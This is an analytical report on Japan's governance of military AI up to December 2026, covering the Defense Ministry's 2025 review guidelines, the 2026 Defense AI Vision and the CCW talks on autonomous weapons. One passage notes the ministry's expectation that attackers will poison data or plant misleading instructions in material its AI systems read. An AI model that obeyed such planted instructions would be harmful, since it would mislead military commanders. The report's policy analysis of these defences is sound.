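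One of the tools is the Trust in Autonomous Systems Test, which the annex suggests for B-2. People who use a system respond to nine items, such as whether they understand its limitations, and their answers indicate how far they trust it. The test is useful only if the team compares trust with measured performance, because people can trust a poor system. Suppose operators give a ship-recognition program high marks after a week of calm weather, and in fog it then mistakes one trawler in ten for a patrol boat. Their score would be evidence of the over-reliance that B-2 is supposed to prevent.

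The annex matches 14 tools to requirements B-2 to B-6, but none to B-1 or B-7, which concern human responsibility and the law. Some of the fairness tools come from civilian work and test for bias by race or gender. A team building a ship-recognition program would need to test for other biases, such as poor accuracy on wooden fishing boats.

The American programme behind the toolkit has had difficulties. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit for the US Congress published in October 2026, reported that the office in charge of responsible AI had problems with collaboration and staffing, and that the department's January 2026 strategy gives priority to speed. The audit does not show that the tools are bad, and Japan can keep using the open-source software whatever the US government does. But Japanese teams should not assume that the American office will keep the tools up to date.

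### Three invented systems

The following systems are illustrations and do not describe real projects.

A maintenance predictor uses temperature and vibration data from ships' engines to list those likely to fail within a month. It is low-risk because its output affects the repair schedule, not the firing of a weapon. The project team checks it against B-1 to B-7 at progress meetings. Under B-5, the team might find that nearly all the data come from peacetime patrols. Under B-2, it might require mechanics to keep inspecting engines that the software rates as healthy. If the team extended the software to missile launchers and let it disable any launcher it rated as faulty, the output would affect a destructive function, and the project should then go to the legal and policy review.

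A drone boat with a gun, for example, might use AI to identify targets while an operator on shore watches the camera picture and approves each shot. Because the AI's output affects the gun, the legal and policy review comes first. Reviewers would ask how the boat distinguishes a fishing vessel from a warship, whether the operator can see civilians nearby, and what the boat does if it loses its radio link. If the concept requires the boat to hold fire until the link returns, and the other answers are satisfactory, the project can pass and be classified as high-risk.

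The technical reviewers then look at the design. Under B-1, they might reject a screen that gives the operator two seconds to decide. Before testing, they would ask about data from fog, darkness and crowded harbours. If the AI still confused some trawlers with patrol boats, the panel would have to decide how many such mistakes were acceptable, and the guidelines give no figure for this.

The third system is a flying weapon that searches for people and attacks them, with no commander or supervisor and no means of receiving orders. It goes to the legal and policy review and fails A-2, so the ministry cancels the project before it starts. If the designers replaced the machine learning with fixed rules, such as an instruction to attack anything warm that moves, the weapon would fall outside the guidelines' definition of AI and this procedure would not apply. Japan's duties under IHL and its statement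 that it does not intend to develop such weapons would still apply, but the ministry would need another procedure to enforce them.

### Software that only recommends targets

Some military AI is not connected to a weapon. For example, a program at headquarters might rank possible targets for a commander, who decides what to attack and sends orders to a missile unit. The ministry does not say how to classify such a program, so what follows is an inference from its wording.

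The program could count as low-risk because the test concerns destructive functions "within the system in which the equipment is included", and a headquarters computer network contains no missiles. A person also decides whether to act on the program's recommendation before any launch. The ministry designed the classification around autonomous weapons, which supports this reading because a program that only gives advice is not an autonomous weapon.

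There is a good case for classifying the ranking program as high-risk. If "the system" includes the whole chain from sensors to missiles, a ranking that changes the commander's choice also changes what the missiles hit. The wording does not require the effect to be direct. It would also be odd for the drone boat, whose operator approves every shot, to go through two kinds of review while a program that influences hundreds of strikes is left to its own developers. If the program were classified as low-risk, the developers would still have to check for over-reliance, but nobody else would have to confirm that they had done it well.

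The second reading fits the aim of managing risk better, but the text does not settle which is correct. The question matters in practice because the ministry's August 2026 budget request proposed a system that helps select targets and uses existing foreign technology. If the ministry buys such a system ready-made, the guidelines may not apply, because they generally cover prototypes.

### Officials reviewing officials

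The Japan Times reported that objectivity and reliability remain a key challenge because ministry officials screen the projects. The ministry's Japanese overview supports this, as it marks the members of both panels as government personnel. The only private-sector participants are experts whom the technical panel may consult, and they give opinions but do not make the decision.

Internal reviewers have advantages, such as access to secret plans and knowledge of how units work. But they belong to the organisation that wants the equipment and may hesitate to stop a project that senior officials favour. Hinata-Yamaguchi describes the ministry's AI offices as small and many of their projects as new, so the specialists who review a project may be close colleagues of those who run it.

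The ministry's Acquisition, Technology & Logistics Agency, which develops and buys equipment, has an external evaluation committee for research projects. Under the agency's rules, the committee is organisationally independent, hears from outside academics and produces a report. It deals with technical matters and could not replace a legal review, but its existence suggests that secrecy alone does not rule out independent scrutiny, and the ministry could have given it a part in the AI reviews.

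The guidelines' effectiveness also depends on how much companies tell reviewers about AI data they regard as intellectual property, as The Japan Times pointed out. B-4 requires a clear account of the data and algorithms, but the ministry does not specify what a company must hand over, which also gives companies less of the predictability the ministry promised them.

### A "living document"

The ministry gives two reasons for keeping the guidelines flexible. Research projects take many forms, so each team should adapt the procedure to its own work. AI also changes quickly, so today's rules may become outdated. The ministry therefore calls the guidelines a "living document" and plans to update them.

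These are good reasons to revise the technical questions from time to time. They do less to explain why the ministry left the details of the reviews, including how the panels operate, to separate rules, since technology does not determine who may overrule a panel or whether a dissenting member can record an objection.

The ministry may also revise A-2 if international discussions produce new ideas that Japan thinks it should rely on. A revision could relax the test or make it stricter, for example by specifying what human judgment requires. A-1 is firmer because it depends on international law, which the ministry cannot change on its own.

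The ministry decides case by case how to treat projects that were already under way in June 2025, considering the intent of the guidelines and how far the work has progressed. The four example projects on its slides may therefore never go through the full procedure. The underwater vehicle project was due to finish before the guidelines appeared, and the surface vessel and aircraft projects had already started. The ground vehicle project may have started too, since it belongs to the fiscal year that began in April 2025.

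The Defense AI Vision of November 2026 leaves the legality of AI-equipped equipment to the "relevant rules", according to 日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」* (2026). This suggests that the guidelines remain in force. As of early December 2026, only the first edition of the guidelines appeared to exist, and the separate rules for the reviews did not appear to be public. The guidelines do not require the ministry to publish review results, and it is unclear whether any project has been reviewed yet.

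## The wider use of AI and the revised policy, 2025 to December 2026

On 11 April 2025, two months before the MOD issued its development guidelines, Japan sent the United Nations its views on military AI other than LAWS. The General Assembly had asked governments for these views in December 2024.

### The April 2025 paper

In *Working paper submitted by Japan to the United Nations on Artificial Intelligence* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), Japan supports the view that existing international law applies throughout an AI system's life, that armed forces should use AI responsibly, and that humans remain accountable for its effects. Japan expects AI to speed up analysis, improve precision and save labour, and thinks its proper use could help protect civilians. Much of the paper restates the 2024 Basic Policy for a foreign audience, including the seven priority areas and the rule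 that AI supports human decisions.

The new material is mostly about risk. Japan warns that military AI could escalate a conflict, lower the threshold for starting one, or contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and France promised to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends that control to the advice leaders receive before they give an order. Japan calls on the other nuclear powers to make the same promise, but it asks for nothing as specific for conventional weapons.

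It also proposes no prohibitions in this wider field. It calls on states to give each military AI system a well-defined use, to be more open about what they do and to share good practice, and it repeats its concern for civilian research. In Japan's view, then, a headquarters program that recommends targets is subject to the law of armed conflict and to human responsibility, but not to the limits on target types, duration and area that Japan proposes for autonomous weapons. Within 16 months, the MOD requested money to buy such a program.

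### Why the ministry revised its policy

Japan bases its defence planning on three documents from December 2022: the National Security Strategy, the National Defense Strategy and the Defense Buildup Program. The government plans to revise all three by the end of 2026. Defense Minister Shinjiro Koizumi said in May that the new versions would explicitly cover the SDF's use of AI, which he considered necessary for rapid decisions, according to washinmura.jp's *Japanese Government to Explicitly Include AI Use in Self-Defense Forces* (2026). Vesti (2026), a Russian state outlet, reported that he told parliament in October that the ministry would revise its 2024 AI policy in light of this work.

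The ministry's advisers had already called for faster adoption. In April 2026, the Defense Science and Technology Board (2026) argued in *防衛科学技術委員会レポート（AI）* that attacks combining missiles and drones require a command system that merges information from every service at once, and that the United States had committed itself to operations built around AI. The board noted that its report was not the ministry's official view, but four months later the ministry asked for such a system.

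The ministry's request for fiscal 2027, *令和９年度概算要求の概要* (Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2026), lists AI first among nine priorities, ahead of drones and long-range missiles. The main AI project is a decision-support system for the Joint Operations Command, the headquarters that directs all the services together. It would combine data, help select targets and display the current situation. To get the system early, the ministry plans to use existing foreign technology while strengthening Japan's own. A second project, the "AI Orchestrator", would control several AI models and assign each job to the most suitable one based on the job's difficulty and secrecy.

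The ministry left the cost of both projects open until the budget negotiations because it depends on the three revised documents. It gave figures for some other AI work, including at least ¥300 million for forecasting demand for supplies and at least ¥9.7 billion for a drone to accompany Japan's next fighter. The drone would deceive and jam an enemy and make judgments autonomously. It would be a good test of the 2025 Guidelines, which do not define the "destructive capability" that triggers a legal and policy review.

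The ministry also drew lessons from the American attack on Iran. In one document it credited MSS, an AI command system from the US company Palantir, with making rapid attacks possible. It also said AI had sorted huge amounts of information and helped locate senior Iranian officials for "decapitation" strikes. These passages come from *自衛隊指揮ＡＩ導入やめよ* (しんぶん赤旗, 2026), the Japanese Communist Party newspaper's report of a parliamentary hearing on 1 December. Taku Yamazoe, a Communist legislator, chose them to argue that the SDF should abandon command AI, so they may not represent the whole document. According to the newspaper, the officials who answered him did not dispute the quotations.

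### The CCW Review Conference of November 2026

While the ministry was preparing its new policy, the CCW states met in Geneva for the review conference they hold every five years. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan was among the countries that blocked progress towards binding rules on LAWS at the previous conference, in 2021. Japan's later statements are more favourable to rule-making but still avoid saying whether the rules should be binding. In November 2025, Japan (2025) promised to spare no effort in forming "effective rules" and said that the severe security environment made it more important to balance security against humanitarian concerns.

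Japan's clearest recent statement came from its ambassador at the preparatory meeting on 7 September (Ichikawa, 2026, *Statement delivered by Ambassador ICHIKAWA Tomiko*). She said that norms on LAWS should be "both universal and effective" and that states should work towards rules that can command consensus. She also repeated Japan's wish to keep the talks in the CCW. She did not call for negotiations on a protocol or rule them out. 日本時事新聞 confirmed that Japan attended the conference itself but found no published document containing Japan's remarks there (*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026).

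Other governments made specific proposals. The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029, because states could apply it without waiting for ratification and update it as technology changed. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries wanted a new protocol, with a draft ready in 2027 after 25 days of meetings that year. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of binding rules.

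In the early hours of Saturday 21 November, the states agreed to give the Group of Governmental Experts two years to write an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The conference's president told AFP that it chose the word "elaborate" because some countries objected to "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). The experts will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report to the CCW's 2028 meeting. By then they must recommend, again by consensus, what legal form the instrument should take, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol.

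The new mandate still goes further than the previous one, which asked the experts only for the "elements" of an instrument. The conference endorsed the elements that the experts had agreed on 4 September. These describe LAWS as weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention and may cause death. They exclude cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing. A missile would still fit the description if its commander chose only an area of sea and a type of warship, because software would choose the specific ship and the timing.

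Many of the agreed measures resemble those in Japan's 2024 working paper, including that states should operate LAWS under responsible human command, limit the targets, duration, area and scale as appropriate, and be able to deactivate the weapons where feasible. The International Committee of the Red Cross observed that the experts had confirmed general principles of humanitarian law but could not agree on what to forbid or restrict. If so, Japan has won wide acceptance for the kind of limits it favours, but not for its proposed ban on lethal weapons that operate completely without human involvement.

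The General Assembly has moved faster because it votes by majority. In December 2025 it adopted a resolution on LAWS by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee called on the CCW states to proceed to negotiations, by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Japan had voted for the first resolution on LAWS in 2023 and did not vote against the 2026 text, but 日本時事新聞 does not list the supporters, so it is unclear from its report whether Japan voted in favour.

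That newspaper argues that Japan's preference for consensus serves its interests, because a protocol without China, Russia and North Korea would restrict Japan's weapons but not its neighbours'. The argument is reasonable, but Japan has not always followed it. Japan belongs to the treaty banning anti-personnel mines and presided over that treaty's annual meeting in 2025, although the United States, Russia and China have never joined. It evidently believes that some binding rules are worth having without the major powers. It has not explained why autonomous weapons are different, beyond saying that effective rules need every state with advanced technology to take part.

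### The Defense AI Vision

The MOD published the Defense AI Vision on 27 November, six days after the Geneva decision. Koizumi said that day that the Vision aimed to turn AI and data into power to protect the country and to connect the SDF's separate capabilities (小島, 2026, *防衛省はなぜAI活用を急ぐのか*). The ministry says the Vision builds on the Basic Policy and moves from individual uses of AI to a change in how Japan exercises its defence power.

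By 日本時事新聞's account, the ministry wants three shifts. The SDF should turn information quickly into decisions and action. Humans should command and take responsibility. The ministry should choose its own AI and keep improving it. Five principles then govern the use of AI:

1. humans hold judgment and responsibility;
2. use is responsible and follows laws and rules;
3. systems are safe, reliable, transparent and accountable;
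4. the ministry secures lasting, autonomous access to the technology and data it needs;
5. adoption starts from the mission, happens quickly and leads to improvement.

The third principle is an advance on the Basic Policy. Because an AI system's performance can change after it enters service, the ministry wants monitoring, regular re-evaluation, checks at each update and the ability to return to an earlier version. It also wants to be able to trace the data and processing that influenced a decision, where technically possible and reasonable. The 2025 Guidelines do not cover systems after development, and these requirements begin to fill that gap. They are still principles, though, and the ministry has not yet assigned the checks to any office.

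The ministry lists seven fields of work for AI: intelligence analysis, command and control, dangerous missions that drones and robots could take over, cybersecurity, logistics, office work, and training and international activities. Training and international activities is a new field. Target detection and identification, which came first on the 2024 list, is no longer a separate field, although the analysis of radar tracks and satellite images covers some of it. The ministry wants the seven fields to work as a continuous chain, from incoming information to a commander's decision and then to the movement and supply of units.

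Errors can also pass from one stage of a chain to the next, and the ministry plans for some of these. It expects attackers to tamper with data or plant misleading instructions in material that an AI system reads, and it will look for ways to continue a mission when communications or the AI fail. For command and control, the ministry says it wants AI to organise information and narrow the options, but not to make the decisions. It also says commanders should be able to see, as far as possible, the assumptions behind a recommendation and how certain it is.

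| | Basic Policy, July 2024 | Defense AI Vision, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of AI | Help solve problems that people have identified | Change how Japan exercises its defence power |
| Wording on humans | Users must ensure human involvement | "Humans bear ultimate command and responsibility" |
| AI agents | Treats AI as answering a task someone has set | Expects agents to carry out a series of tasks within set authority |
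| Suppliers | Warns that generative AI services may train on staff input | Avoid over-reliance on any supplier and keep the ability to stop or switch |
| Measures of success | In the 2025 review, the ministry counted AI projects | Quality and speed of decisions, safety, workload and total cost |

The last row shows the ministry's response to outside reviewers who criticised its measures in 2025. The ministry now says it will judge AI by how missions and work have changed, not by the number of systems it has introduced. This is harder than counting systems, because the ministry needs to know how long decisions took, and how good they were, before it introduced the AI.

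The ministry's head of digital affairs will put the Vision into effect and also take charge of AI and data. A new organisation for data management will report to this official. This arrangement should help with the scattered data that slowed earlier work, although it gives one person three jobs. The ministry will first make an inventory of its data, including who is responsible for each set and who may use it.

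The ministry will set funding and dates in an execution plan that it has not yet written. For each priority project, the plan will specify the people responsible, timetable, resources and measures of success, and at set stages the ministry will decide whether to continue, change or end the project. The plan may have to fit a smaller budget than the ministry expected. According to 小島, Kyodo reported in late November that the government was considering just under ¥60 trillion for defence over the five years from fiscal 2027. The ministry had estimated ¥70 trillion to ¥80 trillion.

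### Command, responsibility and checking

*Japan Defence Ministry's new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026), a Kyodo report carried by The Straits Times, described the sentence "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility" as stronger than the 2024 policy's language on human oversight. That description is reasonable, because "involvement" could mean as little as an officer pressing a button on a machine's advice, while command implies authority over what happens and responsibility means that someone must answer for it. The ministry also says that people must set an AI system's purpose and the limits of its authority, follow what it is doing, and be able to intervene. It wants users and supervisors to train against automation bias and to compare AI recommendations with other information.

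But the Vision also moves away from a system in which people only check AI outputs. Under the new arrangement, people decide in advance what the AI may do, supervise it according to the use and the risk, and step in when necessary, so they might never see many of the outputs. On this reading, the ministry has strengthened the language about who is responsible for a result but loosened the requirement that someone look at each result before it takes effect, so a commander can be responsible for a decision that nobody examined.

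A hypothetical example shows why both readings are plausible. An AI agent monitors the sea around a chain of islands overnight. It compares radar tracks with satellite images, sends drones to inspect unclear contacts, and keeps a list of suspected warships. An analyst who had to confirm 400 identifications in one night would probably stop looking carefully long before finishing. A commander could instead let the agent redirect drones, forbid it to pass any contact to a missile unit, and require it to alert an officer when its evidence conflicts. These limits could give people more control than 400 hurried approvals. But if the agent mistook a trawler for a patrol boat, it might send drones after the trawler and rely on the mistake in its later assessments for hours, so that the entry would look well supported to the officer who read the list at dawn.

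The change brings the ministry's general AI policy closer to Japan's position on autonomous weapons, which already allows a commander to make the important judgments before launch. That position includes limits the commander should set, such as on area and duration. The Vision has no equivalent list for an AI agent and does not specify which tasks still need a person's approval each time. If the execution plan required approval for every target but only occasional checks on translations, that would support the stricter reading. If it left both to a general duty to supervise, the looser reading would be right.

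Responsibility is also unsettled. At the hearing on 1 December, Yamazoe asked who would be responsible if the SDF gave a wrong order or took a wrong action under AI. A ministry official replied that the ministry would "continue to consider" the matter, しんぶん赤旗 reported. The ministry had promised four days earlier that humans would bear responsibility, but it could not yet say whether that meant the commander, the supervising officer, the unit that approved the system, the office that bought it or someone else.

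The Vision changes little on weapons. In it, the ministry repeats Japan's existing statement that the country does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement, but does not turn that statement into a prohibition.

### Defence-only policy and foreign suppliers

Under its defence-only policy (専守防衛), Japan uses force only in response to an attack and only as far as self-defence requires. On 7 September 2026, 中国网, a Chinese state news site, reported in a headline that Japanese media thought the military use of AI might violate this policy. The Chinese government has an interest in presenting Japan as a threat, so the headline is weak evidence of Japanese opinion. Yamazoe's questions in parliament are better evidence that the concern exists in Japan, though he speaks for a small opposition party.

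Yamazoe objected that the ministry had praised AI's part in a first strike on Iran, and asked whether it approved of such attacks. The head of the ministry's Defense Policy Bureau replied that the document was not an assessment under international law. It is reasonable to study how a weapon performed without ruling on whether the war was legal. But the reply did not address Yamazoe's other point, that news reports had blamed the mistaken bombing of a school on excessive reliance on MSS. If those reports are right, the bombing is relevant to the system's performance as well as to the law, and the ministry should want to examine it, given its concern about automation bias.

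Yamazoe also warned that foreign command AI could draw the SDF into pre-emptive strikes on other countries under the direction of American military AI. The evidence does not support a warning this strong, because Japan's 2022 strategy allows counterstrikes on an attacker's territory but rules out pre-emptive ones, and buying software does not change that rule. A more modest concern is that an AI error could make a first strike look like a counterstrike. The government may have only minutes to judge whether an attack on Japan has begun, and AI may have selected and summarised the evidence it relies on. The ministry states in the Vision that humans make the final judgment about an opponent's intentions, but they would base it on material that AI had already filtered.

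小島, a technology columnist, thinks it will be hard for the ministry to avoid over-reliance on any supplier when American companies lead in AI. The ministry has partly anticipated this, since it says that autonomy does not mean making everything in Japan. It wants to decide for itself when to update, stop or replace a system, and to check whether it can take its data and specifications elsewhere when a contract ends. 小島 infers that the ministry expects to use American models but wants to remain free to stop using them.

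That freedom will be easier to keep for some systems than for others. In the AI Orchestrator, the ministry could replace one language model with another for translation with little disruption to users. A targeting system that hundreds of officers have trained on, and that connects to Japan's sensors and secret data, would be much harder to replace. The ministry also wants its AI to work closely with that of US forces, which favours buying what they use. The government was studying a command system with Japanese AI at its core and foreign technology alongside it, according to an August Yomiuri newspaper report relayed by the Chinese outlet 看看新闻 (2026). Under the budget request, the first decision-support system would start with existing foreign technology, so the terms of the contract will largely determine whether the ministry can switch later.
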